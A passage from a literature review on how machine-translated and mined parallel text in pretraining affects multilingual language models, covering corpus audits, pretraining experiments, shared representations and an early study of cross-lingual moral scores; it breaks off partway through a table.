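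The score measures whether a match stands out, which doesn't guarantee that it is a translation. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, found the English sentence "The prime minister of the UK is Boris Johnson" paired with a Dutch sentence meaning "The prime minister of the Netherlands is Mark Rutte". To use invented numbers, suppose that the Dutch text contains no sentence about Johnson, that this pair has a similarity of 0.88 and that the near matches of each sentence average 0.80, which gives a margin of 1.10. A correct translation of *Thank you very much* might have a similarity of 0.95 but a margin of only 1.03, because many phrases are nearly identical to it and the near matches average 0.92. A threshold of 1.05 would keep the wrong pair and discard the correct one.

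The choice of embedding program also affects which mined pairs rank highest. Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva (2025), in *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages*, used three programs to rank mined pairs in English, Sinhala and Tamil. XLM-R's top pairs were mostly short and had untranslated text in common, such as acronyms and web addresses. LaBSE favoured pairs with the same numbers or dates, while a later version of LASER favoured ordinary prose. Some of the top pairs were correct translations but nearly useless, such as "July 21:" and its Tamil equivalent.

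Pairing quality also depends on where the program looks for matches. *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (2020) contrasts CCMatrix, which compares every sentence in one language with every sentence in another, with CCAligned, which first pairs web pages and then looks for matches only within each pair. The second approach should avoid many chance resemblances, but it fails if the paired pages are not translations of each other.

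### Audits of mined pairs

Kreutzer and colleagues had 51 volunteers check about 100 lines from each of 205 corpora in five large collections. Three of the collections contained sentences paired with their supposed translations, and the other two contained single-language text. Averaged over the languages checked, 68% of the WikiMatrix pairs were in the right languages but did not match in meaning, compared with 29% in CCAligned and 19% in ParaCrawl. Weighting languages by their amount of text changes these figures to 47%, 32% and 15%. WikiMatrix takes its pairs from Wikipedia, which is a risky source because its articles in two languages often cover the same subject without being translations. CCAligned had other faults, and nearly a third of its lines were not language.

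Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately chose many of the smallest languages, so these percentages don't describe the collections as a whole. They also told the volunteers to be forgiving if most of the meaning came across, so nearly correct pairs, such as those that differ only by a "not", could have passed. The audit doesn't show how many such pairs there are.

More recent audits suggest that the problem remains. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, applied the same categories to Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. NLLB, a newer mined collection, lists 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs. Of the 100 they sampled, 99 were unusable, with faults that included text in the wrong language and mismatched pairs. One native speaker did the checking, but a few mistaken labels would hardly change the result.

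Larger languages have this problem too. *CAT-Translate* (2026) reports significant translation errors in most Japanese–English entries in ccMatrix, NLLB and HPLT, although it based this on inspecting some entries, not on a formal audit. Such errors could have affected the count by Thompson and colleagues, which used ccMatrix. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), which drew on ccMatrix and NLLB, reports a milder result from a check of 50 pairs, with an average quality of 2.94 out of 5 and severe problems in 6%.

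Pairs from a single careful publisher can be much better matched. In *UPRPRC* (2025), a collection of United Nations documents, language models classified 94% to 99% of the matches as correct, depending on the model.

### Text that developers translate on purpose

Crawled pages usually enter training as separate documents, so a model may be trained on an English article and its Swahili translation thousands of documents apart. Misaligned pairs enter training directly only if developers add mined pairs. The open model in *Apertus* (2025) was trained on both web documents from the FineWeb2 collection, which were quality-filtered only in the 20 largest languages, and translated sentence pairs from European Parliament proceedings and a second collection.

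Developers also translate large amounts of text themselves. The table compares three such corpora and gives their sizes in tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

| Corpus | Original text | Direction | Translation system | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineTranslations | FineWeb2, web pages in over 500 languages | Into English | Gemma 3 27B | Over 1 trillion tokens |
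| TransWebEdu | FineWeb-Edu, English educational pages | From English into 9 languages | NLLB-200-1.3B | 1.7 trillion tokens |
| MultiSynt/MT | Nemotron-CC, English web pages | From English into 36 languages | OPUS-MT and HPLT-MT | 4.8 trillion tokens |

FineTranslations, which Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face released in 2026, translates text into English, the opposite direction from the other two. If translation imports norms, this corpus should bring other societies' norms into English. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026) reports that the developers capped each language at 50 billion tokens and left out languages whose text was mostly from the Bible or Wikipedia. The amounts still vary widely. Kunz lists about 60 billion words of source text for Indonesian and 15 million for Upper Sorbian, a minority language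 in Germany. Some of the source text in small languages was probably machine-translated from English, so translating it back would return American or British advice to its original language.

*Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes TransWebEdu, a corpus made by splitting 100 billion tokens of English documents into sentences, translating each sentence separately and putting the documents back together. This method can obscure who "she" refers to, which could matter in a moral dilemma. The corpus contains every document in ten languages, but Wang and colleagues shuffled the documents before training their model, so versions of the same document rarely appeared close together. Their model is therefore a better test of translated text than of pairing.

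A translated corpus can be much larger than the native text collected in the same language. The Maltese portion of *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) is 182 times the size of the Maltese text in HPLT 3.0, a large collection of crawled web pages. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) also describes another translated corpus of about a trillion tokens.

Kreutzer and colleagues warn that developers often train translation systems on mined pairs and then use those systems to translate training data for other models. A language model could then pick up errors from misaligned pairs that were never in its own training data.

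### From exposure to effect

Audits can only approximate the text a model may have been trained on, because developers filter what they crawl and use some sources more heavily than others. Audits also can't show how translated text affects a model's refusals or moral verdicts, such as whether it imports norms or just leaves the model with a poor grasp of the language. Comparing languages by their share of translated text wouldn't separate these effects, since the languages with the most machine translation also tend to have the least text of any kind. Separating them requires models that differ only in the translated text they were trained on.

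## Pretraining experiments with machine-translated text

Several groups have trained models on translated documents and compared them with models trained on other text. They used the translations as ordinary training text, without joining them to their originals. Almost all of these experiments measured language skill or knowledge, not values.

### Early results with small models

Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, translated web documents from English into Hindi and Gujarati, and vice versa. They trained small models, with 28 million or 85 million parameters, on either native or translated text.

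On Hindi comprehension tests, the larger model averaged 77.6% after training on native text and 74.3% after training on translated text. Doshi and colleagues nearly closed this gap in two steps. They first used a small model trained on native Hindi to filter out translated documents to which it assigned low probability, which raised the average to 76.6%. They then extended the larger model's training by 10% with native text, which raised the average to 77.5%.

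These steps helped less with English grammar. On a test of telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100, training on native text gave 40.3 and training on text translated from Hindi gave 31.1. Filtering and extra native text raised the lower score only to 35.8. Results also depended on the source language. Across a set of English tests, the smaller model averaged 70.9 with native text, 68.6 with filtered translations from Hindi and 60.5 with filtered translations from Gujarati. Doshi and colleagues suggest that Hindi did better than Gujarati because Hindi web text already contains a lot of English, or because the translations from Gujarati were worse.

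### TransWebLLM

Wang and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, training the 1.3-billion-parameter model TransWebLLM from scratch on about 1.5 trillion tokens of English educational pages and their translations into nine languages. They compared it with existing open models on multiple-choice tests of reading, science and common sense. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Average of nine non-English languages | Indonesian | Swahili | Welsh |
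|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransWebLLM | 1.3 billion | 1.5 trillion | 43.8 | 47.5 | 44.4 | 38.7 |
| Gemma | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.2 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 42.3 | 46.2 | 38.0 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.3 billion | 9 trillion | 40.4 | 44.7 | 38.3 | 31.8 |

TransWebLLM matched Gemma, a model twice its size, and its lead was largest in Swahili and Welsh, which have little native text. In English it scored 56.3, well below Qwen2.5's 62.9. The other models differ from it in many ways besides their share of translated text, so the comparison shows that translated text can produce a competitive small model, but not that such text works better than native text.

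The tests may also favour TransWebLLM, since most of them are translations of English tests. In French, TransWebLLM narrowly beat CroissantLLM, a model trained on 3 trillion tokens, half of them French, by 46.1 to 45.7. But on tests of French grammar and vocabulary, TransWebLLM averaged 65.1, while CroissantLLM averaged 79.0 and the weakest of the other rivals averaged 72.3. A model can apparently do well on translated reasoning tests in a language while doing rather poorly on tests of its grammar and vocabulary.

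### Adding general web text

Wang and colleagues then continued training for about 90 billion tokens, half from the same translated corpus and half from general web pages in all ten languages. A later stage of 60 billion tokens also included synthetic multiple-choice questions, code and question-answer data.

| Test | TransWebLLM | After adding general web text | After the later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
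| Indonesian cultural reasoning | 48.84 | 57.61 | 58.95 |
| French grammar | 67.23 | 73.11 | 78.15 |
| French vocabulary | 63.03 | 76.47 | 73.95 |
| Average of nine non-English languages, main tests | 43.83 | 44.77 | 45.52 |

The Indonesian test, COPAL-ID, asks for the more plausible cause or effect of a situation. Native speakers wrote it from scratch, in both standard Indonesian and the colloquial speech of Jakarta. Each question has two options, and the original model did no better than guessing. Training on web text raised the model's score by almost 9 points, compared with about 1 point on the main tests. The amount of new text was small, roughly 4.5 billion tokens per language.

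The French results are less certain. The scores are consistent with tests of only 119 questions each. If the tests were that small, the grammar gain amounts to seven more correct answers, which could be chance. The vocabulary gain amounts to 16 more, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The improvement could come from native text, from a wider range of topics or from more training. More training seems the weakest explanation for the Indonesian result. The extra 90 billion tokens lengthened training by only 6%, and the later 60 billion added just 1.3 points. But the later stage used a different mixture and started from a better model, so it isn't a proper control. Wang and colleagues report no run that continued on translated text alone.

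Topic coverage is a more likely explanation. The translated educational pages probably have little about everyday life in Jakarta. *Marco-MoE* (2026) reports that synthetic questions on culture-specific topics raised a model's scores on tests of local knowledge, so text doesn't have to be native to help. The questions were multiple-choice, though, and practice with that format may explain some of the gain. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that synthetic rewrites of web text worked better when mixed with original web text than alone. That experiment involved no translation, so adding ordinary web text can help for reasons other than correcting translationese.

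The general web text was probably not purely native either, because Wang and colleagues sampled it at random from Indonesian pages in a web crawl, and Thompson and colleagues found machine-translated pages to be common. Native authorship and local topics probably both contributed, since pages by Indonesians are often about Indonesia. Translating general English pages into Indonesian and adding those instead would help separate their effects.

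### Native and translated text on equal budgets

Idahl and colleagues compared translated and native text more directly. They trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the corpus. On standard tests in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translated text scored about 15% higher in relative terms than those trained on native text. They matched the native-text models' final score after only 28 billion tokens.

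However, the translated pages came from the highest-rated part of an English collection, while the native text had gone through a different filter. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the English source may explain the entire gain. They also found that most of the standard test questions were closer in meaning to documents in the translated corpus than to those in the native one.

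In Norwegian, the results depended on where the test came from. Models trained on native text did better throughout training at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the Norwegian public broadcaster. Late in training, models trained on translated text did better on Norwegian versions of two English common-sense tests. This fits the French results for TransWebLLM. It also fits the idea that translated text crowds out native text, because every translated page in these runs replaced a native one. But each model was trained only once, so small differences may be noise.

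An AI judge rated the translated-text models' continuations as at least as fluent as those of the native models. But human readers more often preferred the native models in five of six languages, although the number of judgments per language ranged from 20 in Spanish to 243 in Swedish.

Using translated text instead of natural text reduced local knowledge only slightly in an experiment by NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026). They continued training an existing model on 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them in Indian languages, and tested it on questions from Indian exams. Its score rose from 47.1 to between 61.7 and 62.1 with three mixtures of natural web and PDF text, to 60.8 with translated text alone, and to 63.3 with a mixture that contained 8 billion translated tokens.

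These are also single runs, and the best mixture changed the shares of the other sources too. The translated text came from English Wikimedia pages, which cover India at length, so this experiment may understate the harm from less relevant translations. The results still suggest that a modest amount of translated text can be added to native text without harming local knowledge. Whether the same holds for local moral judgments is unknown.

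### Translationese and grammar

Kunz looked at what translated text does to a model's command of the language itself. Each of Kunz's models had 125 million parameters and learned English from 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text. The text was either native English from the web or English translations from one of 24 languages. The main measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text:

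$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each token w_i, given the tokens before it. A model that always split its probability evenly among 15 possible next tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 15. Lower perplexity is better, and scores are comparable only if the models split text into tokens the same way, as Kunz's did.

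When trained on 1 gigabyte of text, the native model had a perplexity of 15.25 on native English web text, and the best model trained on translations, which were from Swedish, had 20.96. The native model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 6.6%, compared with 4.8% for the Swedish one. Translationese may not account for the whole gap, because the native model's training text came from the same web collection as the test. The gap was smaller on news passages from another source, where the native model scored 11.75 and the best models trained on translations scored 13.28.

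The difference in grammar was smaller. Kunz tested the models on pairs of sentences such as *The dogs bark* and *The dogs barks*, checking which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. The native model assigned it to the correct sentence in 75.44% of pairs (76.01% according to Kunz's running text) and the Swedish one in 74.37%. Among the 19 languages with a full gigabyte of text, Javanese scored lowest, at 68.95%. With only 100 megabytes, the Swedish model scored slightly higher than the native one.

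Kunz then examined which properties of the translated text correlated with better results. Lexical diversity, the number of different words relative to the length of the text, correlated with lower perplexity on web text at 100 megabytes (−0.51), but not at 1 gigabyte (−0.01). Translation quality, measured on a separate set of texts, strongly predicted lower perplexity at both sizes, with correlations of about −0.8, but did not predict grammar scores.

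At 1 gigabyte, the similarity between the source language's syntax and that of English did predict grammar. The correlation was 0.61, but it fell to 0.32 when Kunz used the languages' ranks, so a few languages may account for much of it. The corpora also differed in topic and noise, which could affect all the correlations. Still, models trained on translations from languages with similar syntax were somewhat better at predicting each other's training text, so the source language apparently leaves a recognizable pattern in the English, beyond random errors.

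Kunz translated text into English, whereas developers usually translate out of it. Machine translation into English tends to be better, so Kunz expects the harm to be greater in smaller languages. Kunz didn't test for any effect on values. A drop of one or two points in grammar seems unlikely to make a model confuse who wronged whom in a dilemma, but much worse translations might.

### Toxicity and the missing test of values

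Of the outcomes measured in these experiments, toxicity detection is the closest to values. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) trained models with 124 million to 774 million parameters on native or translated text in Indonesian and Tamil. They continued training some of the translated-text models on native text, then trained all the models on translated examples of each task and tested them on native examples. The table shows the accuracy of the largest Indonesian models, averaged over the answer categories.

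| Pretraining text | Sentiment | Logical inference | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 37.1 | 41.0 |
| Native | 63.7 | 56.6 | 54.7 |
| Translated | 62.6 | 61.6 | 45.2 |
| Translated, then native | 63.7 | 61.4 | 48.3 |

Translated text worked about as well as native text for recognizing sentiment and better for logical inference. For toxicity, pretraining on translated text was barely better than no pretraining, and training on another billion native tokens closed only about a third of the gap with the native model. The native model had seen more text, 4.3 billion tokens compared with 2.9 billion, but that doesn't explain why it did worse on logical inference.

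Velasco and Roque attribute the toxicity result to cultural nuance. The models may not have learned Indonesian insults and slang, or they may have learned a different standard for what counts as offensive. Only the second would be a difference in norms. Even then, the task tests skill at classifying messages, and a model that classifies them badly might still refuse to write abuse when asked. It could also plausibly help someone use an insult it doesn't recognize, but Velasco and Roque didn't test that.

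A brief search found no experiment that varies the translated documents in pretraining and then measures refusals, political opinions or moral judgments. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) comes closest, but it compares moral scores with and without training on parallel text.

The missing experiment would train three models on English and Hindi text, identical except for the Hindi pages. The first would get native Hindi pages, the second the same pages translated into English and back, and the third English pages on similar topics translated into Hindi. The back-translated pages would read like translations but keep their Indian content, which would help to separate the effects of a poor grasp of Hindi from those of imported norms. After identical post-training, researchers would give all three models harmful requests and dilemmas originally written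 in each language, along with their translations. They would then count how many more answers flip when a prompt is translated than when it is reworded in the same language.

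## Pretraining experiments with paired translations

Paired text can make a model's answers more consistent through shared representations only if it produces those representations and they affect the answers. Several groups have tested one of these conditions, mostly in small models trained from scratch. They measured internal activations, translation, language skill and factual recall, but not values.

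### Four English–Finnish models

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, about 80% English and 20% Finnish. Sentences paired with their translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. To keep the subject matter similar, they drew 5% of every model's text from the same collection of translated sentences. The 0% model therefore presumably saw such sentences too, but without their translations beside them, so the experiment tests the effect of pairing rather than exposure to translated text.

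They examined the finished models in five ways. One was to plot the activations for 997 sentence pairs along the two directions in which the activations varied most. In the middle layers of all four models, the English and Finnish points overlapped heavily, so language was not the main source of variation there. Another was to measure how similar the activations of a sentence and its translation were. This was less informative, because even an untrained model gave translations more similar activations than random pairs. The reason may be that names are often spelled the same in both languages.

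Canonical correlation analysis is more flexible. It looks for a weighted combination of the English activations, X, and one of the Finnish activations, Y, that rise and fall together across sentence pairs:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xa,\ Yb)$$

Here a and b are the two sets of weights. The method then finds further combinations, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The final score averages the correlations, giving more weight to combinations that account for more of the activations. It peaked near 0.7 in every model, well above the scores for an untrained model or for shuffled pairs. The peak did not depend on the amount of paired text.

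Leino and Tiedemann also counted language-specific neurons, whose activity indicates which language a sentence is in. Using a fairly loose threshold, they found that 4,666 of the 0% model's 132,096 neurons were specific to Finnish and 3,448 to English. The models trained with paired text had about 3–4% fewer Finnish-specific neurons and 7–8% fewer English-specific ones. But the 5% model had no fewer English-specific neurons than the 2% model, and the counts rose during training in all four models. They therefore question whether the count is a good measure of shared representations.

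Finally, they altered the activations to make the models continue English stories in Finnish, and an AI judge rated the coherence of the continuations from 1 to 4. The 5% model scored 2.46 and the 0% model 2.32. But the 5% model also wrote more coherent Finnish when given the stories in Finnish, and the difference between the two conditions was about 0.57 points for both models. Early in training, this difference had been smallest in the 5% model and largest in the 0% model. Pairing may therefore help shared representations develop faster without changing the final result.

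The experiment may understate the effect of clean pairs. More than half of the sentence pairs came from CCMatrix, so some were probably misaligned. Leino and Tiedemann acknowledge that the 0% model's web text may also have contained translations. Translated pages are common, so this text probably included Finnish versions of English pages as separate documents, although nobody has checked. The results also come from one language pair and one model at each level of paired text.

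### Similar structure without pairs

Models may develop similar representations of different languages because people use those languages to describe much the same world. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models each trained on a single language. Their measure compared which sentences each model treats as similar. Across 36 language pairs, the average score was 0.76 when the sentences were translations of each other and 0.18 when they were shuffled.

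The similarity extended to how activations affected the models' answers. Zhou and colleagues used translated sentences to find a rotation that mapped the English model's activations onto the German model's. They then inserted a rotated English activation into the German model while it was completing a factual statement, such as one naming a country's capital. In most cases, the German model switched to the English model's answer.

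This result also changes how to interpret the Finnish experiment. Canonical correlation ignores linear transformations, including rotations, so it can be high even if a model represents two languages in different parts of its activation space. A model whose refusal depends on a particular English activation might then not refuse the same request in Finnish. The overlapping points and the scarcity of language-specific neurons in the middle layers suggest that the English and Finnish representations share more than structure, but neither test shows whether a learned behaviour would carry over from one language to the other.

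### Why translation suffers most

Pairing has a much clearer effect on translation. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English and either French, German or Spanish. They removed every document that contained both languages, about 2% of the text. Of these documents, 14% were parallel, such as theses with abstracts in two languages, dictionaries and Airbnb listings. Another 72% mixed languages without translating, as in forum discussions, and the rest combined unrelated text.

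They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how much of a translation's wording matches a human reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the model's translation that also occur in the reference, and c and r are the lengths of the translation and the reference. The term with c and r lowers the score of translations that are shorter than the reference. Identical wording scores 100, but a good translation in different words can score far lower.

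| Training text | Translation (BLEU) | Answering in a different language from the passage | Finding an answer in a foreign passage | Choosing a plausible continuation in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All web text | 22.3 | 30.4 | 21.7 | 38.0 |
| Without two-language documents | 9.8 | 27.5 | 23.2 | 38.5 |
| Parallel documents restored | 20.2 | 31.7 | 22.1 | 38.4 |
| Mixed-language documents restored | 12.4 | 29.5 | 19.7 | 37.9 |

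The last three columns give percentages of correct answers. Removing the documents more than halved the translation score, and restoring only the parallel ones recovered most of the loss. The other scores changed much less. Some of the study's remaining tests provide little evidence about pairing, because the models scored close to chance on them. In French, German and Spanish, for example, they scored around 50% at deciding whether two sentences were paraphrases. They scored well above chance at choosing plausible continuations, so the stability of those scores is more informative.

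Much of the drop in translation occurred because the model answered in the wrong language. Without two-language documents, the English–German model produced German for only 43.6% of the sentences it was asked to translate into German, compared with 86.6% for the model trained on all the text. Most of the other outputs were in English. The translations that were in German were also worse, scoring 7.7 instead of 17.4. They usually kept the gist but lost details. For example, one said that a man was a hero to his *Familie* ("family") and his wife, where the English had "kids".

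The models' activations show a similar pattern. Shao and colleagues measured how often the closest match in the other language for a sentence or word was its correct translation. In a middle layer, removing two-language documents lowered this share only from 93.7% to 92.5% for sentences, but from 68.7% to 55.1% for words. In an earlier layer, the share for words fell from 40.7% to 19.7%. A model can therefore match sentences that mean roughly the same thing without reliably matching their words. Paired text can greatly improve translation by training a model to match words and to switch languages on request, while barely changing its shared representations of whole sentences.

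A model may recognize a request for a nerve agent in another language from the gist alone. A moral verdict is more likely to depend on a detail, such as whether someone apologized immediately or a week later. Paired translations might therefore matter more for moral dilemmas than for blatantly harmful requests, but Shao and colleagues tested neither. Their filter also left translations in the corpus when the two versions were in separate documents.

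### Joining documents with their translations

*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on the same translated text that differed only in whether the translations were paired. The models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on TransWebEdu, Wang and colleagues' machine-translated corpus. Each document was joined to its translation in one condition, while in the other the two versions were separate documents in random order.

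Across 200 billion tokens of training, joining gave no consistent advantage in language understanding. The English–French models differed by at most 1.64 percentage points, and the English–Swahili models by at most 1.44. Huang and colleagues then switched methods after 100 billion tokens and trained for another 20 billion. The table compares all four approaches at 120 billion tokens.

| Training | Understanding, English–French | BLEU, English–French | Understanding, English–Swahili | BLEU, English–Swahili |
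|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate throughout | 47.74% | 19.25 | 49.38% | 9.07 |
| Joined throughout | 46.18% | 14.23 | 48.07% | 12.28 |
| Joined, then separate | 47.79% | 34.03 | 50.11% | 13.18 |
| Separate, then joined | 47.59% | 22.34 | 50.11% | 1.54 |

Training on joined documents and then on separate ones gave the best translation scores, but understanding hardly improved in the English–French model. When Huang and colleagues switched methods, they also gradually lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They kept the rate constant for the models that didn't switch. Lowering the rate often improves a model by itself, and no run continued with separate documents at a falling rate, so some of the gains may not come from pairing.

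The translation scores also depended heavily on the prompt. The English–French model trained on separate and then joined documents scored 9.42 on one set of English sentences when the prompt labelled the languages "English" and "French", and 40.90 on the same sentences when the labels were "English phrase" and "French phrase". The model could evidently translate the sentences, so the lower score reflects how it responded to the prompt, not a lack of shared meaning across the two languages.

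Joining did teach the models to make use of a translation when one was present. Huang and colleagues measured how much better a model predicted a passage after reading its translation than after reading an unrelated text in the same language:

$$\text{benefit} = L(\text{passage} \mid \text{unrelated text}) - L(\text{passage} \mid \text{translation})$$

Here L is the prediction error in bits per byte of text. For French passages, the benefit was 0.345 with separate documents, 0.458 with joined documents and 0.443 when separate documents followed joined ones. But the models trained only on joined documents were worse at predicting text in a single language. Huang and colleagues suggest that this mismatch between joined training documents and single-language text explains why pairing did so little for ordinary language tests. The same problem could arise with values, because someone who asks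 for advice in Swahili doesn't usually include an English version of the question.

In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) report results more favourable to pairing. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on mostly English text, with about 4.5 billion tokens of Indonesian–English and Chinese–English sentence pairs. In one condition, each sentence appeared next to its translation. In another, each Indonesian or Chinese sentence was followed by a random English sentence from the same collection. With five examples in the prompt, the model trained on true pairs scored 31.8 BLEU on English-to-Indonesian translation, compared with 3.3 for the model trained on random pairs. The model trained on true pairs also did better on common-sense questions in English and Indonesian, though the English difference was small (51.3% to 50.6%) and came from one run of each model.

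Pairing may have helped more in Qorib and colleagues' experiment because the rest of the corpus was only about 0.2% Indonesian and 0.1% Chinese, whereas Huang and colleagues' models had equal amounts of both languages. The two studies also seem to disagree about timing. Qorib and colleagues found that pairs worked best at the end of training, and that models lost the ability to translate if the pairs came first. But they followed the early pairs with a long stretch of mostly English text, while Huang and colleagues followed theirs with a short stretch of text in both languages.

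### Do shared representations make answers more consistent?

Representing sentences and their translations more similarly doesn't always change what a model can do. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models on one or two languages using different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Tokenizers with more of their vocabulary devoted to the languages being studied made these representations more similar in the early and middle layers. But they hardly changed how much training on a second language helped or harmed prediction in the first. This may be because representations in the later layers were already highly similar under every tokenizer.

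The most direct evidence on consistency concerns facts. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) briefly continued pretraining two existing models on talks translated into up to 12 languages, plus sentence pairs for Swahili and Bengali. On multiple-choice questions, consistency across languages, measured by RankC, rose from 57.3 to 58.6 in OLMo 2, a model trained mainly on English, but fell from 62.4 to 61.2 in the more multilingual Qwen2.5. Both models became worse at recalling facts without a list of options. The study did not include a comparison with further training on unpaired text, so these changes may not be due to the pairing.

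Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, report more promising results for factual consistency from training on text that switches between languages and from training that explicitly matches words with their translations. Shao and colleagues found only a small benefit from mixed-language documents, but they measured translation and other skills, not consistency, so the findings may not conflict. The results do suggest that how a model learns from two languages together may matter more than the amount of paired text.

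### Deliberately mismatched pairs

*Just Go Parallel* pretrained a model on randomly paired sentences, which comes close to testing the effect of misaligned pairs. Random pairing removed most of the translation benefit of correct pairing, but there is little sign that it did further harm. With examples in the prompt, this model translated better in three of four directions than a model trained on the same foreign sentences without the English ones.

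In *OPENSEAL*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) ran a similar test on a larger model. They continued training the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on English sentences paired with translations in ten languages, most of them Southeast Asian. In a second run, they replaced the translations with unrelated text in the same languages but kept the paired format. BLEU scores were lower in the second run, falling from 38.0 to 23.2 for translation into English and from 31.1 to 22.0 for translation out of English. Accuracy in recognizing paraphrases fell from 64.7% to 62.5%. Scores on logical inference and on choosing plausible causes and effects did not change significantly.

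*On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* also created misaligned pairs by shuffling, but for dedicated translation systems. Random pairs are an imperfect model of the errors on the web. *How to Learn in a Noisy World?* (2024) points out that real misaligned pairs often share part of their meaning. On a 1-to-5 scale for shared meaning, randomly shuffled pairs scored 1.2, while misaligned pairs chosen for similarity to imitate web errors scored 2.6 or 2.7.

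Partially matching pairs could mislead a model more than random ones, because it can learn to ignore pairs that have nothing in common. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (2024) offers weak evidence for this. Word-level errors harmed translation more than sentence-level errors, but the experiment tested fine-tuning on a small number of examples. In *Just Go Parallel*, filtering out low-quality pairs greatly improved English-to-Chinese translation when the prompt contained no examples, but slightly lowered scores in all four directions when it contained five. Qorib and colleagues conclude that models are fairly resilient to noisy pairs at this scale.

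That resilience may not extend to values. A few thousand pairs that match *You may refuse the treatment* with a sentence meaning the opposite would hardly affect an average BLEU score, even if they changed a model's advice to patients. None of these experiments added pairs in which the translation reversed a norm, and none measured refusals, political opinions or moral judgments after training on mismatched text.

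## An early test of parallel training and moral scores

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, which first appeared in 2022, compared moral scores with and without training on paired translations. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues scored the same questions in five languages with two multilingual models, only one of which had been explicitly trained to represent a sentence and its translation in the same way. That model's scores agreed more closely across languages, and the researchers concluded that parallel training more or less removes cultural differences.

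These are small, older models that, like LASER, turn sentences into embeddings and don't write text. They can't refuse a request or give advice, so applying the result to a chatbot's judgments is an inference.

### How MoralDirection scores a sentence

The scores come from MoralDirection, a method that Schramowski, Turan and colleagues developed for the English model BERT in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021). They started with 54 verbs that an earlier method had rated as good, bad or neutral, such as *smile*, *murder* and *go*. They put each verb into the same ten question templates, such as "Should I …?" and "Is it good behaviour to …?", and averaged the ten embeddings to get one vector per verb. Because only the verb changed, differences between the vectors should mainly reflect the verbs' meanings.

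Principal component analysis then finds the direction, m, along which the verb vectors vary most. The score of any new phrase is its position along that direction:

$$m = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1} \operatorname{Var}_i(w \cdot v_i), \qquad \text{score}(x) = \frac{u_x \cdot m}{c}$$

Here vᵢ is the vector for verb i, u_x is the embedding of the new phrase, and c is a constant that scales the scores to a range of about −1 (bad) to 1 (good). In BERT, "killing people" scored −1.0, "killing time" 0.4 and "greeting a friend" 0.8, so the method accounts for some context.

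The direction accounted for only about 26% of the variation among the verb vectors, but the scores correlated at 0.79 with the yes-or-no answers of 234 crowdworkers. With randomly chosen verbs, the correlation was moderate at best. The direction therefore reflects morality partly because Schramowski and colleagues chose verbs from the moral extremes.

A single axis is also simpler than the way models represent morality. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found separate directions for different kinds of moral concern in the OLMo models. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.26, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. If a model were harsher about disloyalty in one language and harsher about cruelty in another, a single score could hide the difference.

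### Agreement between five languages

Hämmerl and colleagues machine-translated the verbs and questions from English into Arabic, Chinese, Czech and German. They began with XLM-R, a model pretrained on web text in 100 languages, but averaging its word-level embeddings gave useless scores, which correlated with the crowdworkers' answers at between −0.30 and 0.10.

They therefore tuned XLM-R on MultiNLI, 433,000 English sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other, and on translations of it into the other four languages. They also tuned five single-language models, each on the version in its own language. They used an existing version of XLM-R as the parallel-trained model. The table shows how strongly the moral scores correlated between languages, with averages calculated from the published correlations.

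| Language pairs | XLM-R without explicit matching | Parallel-trained XLM-R | Single-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
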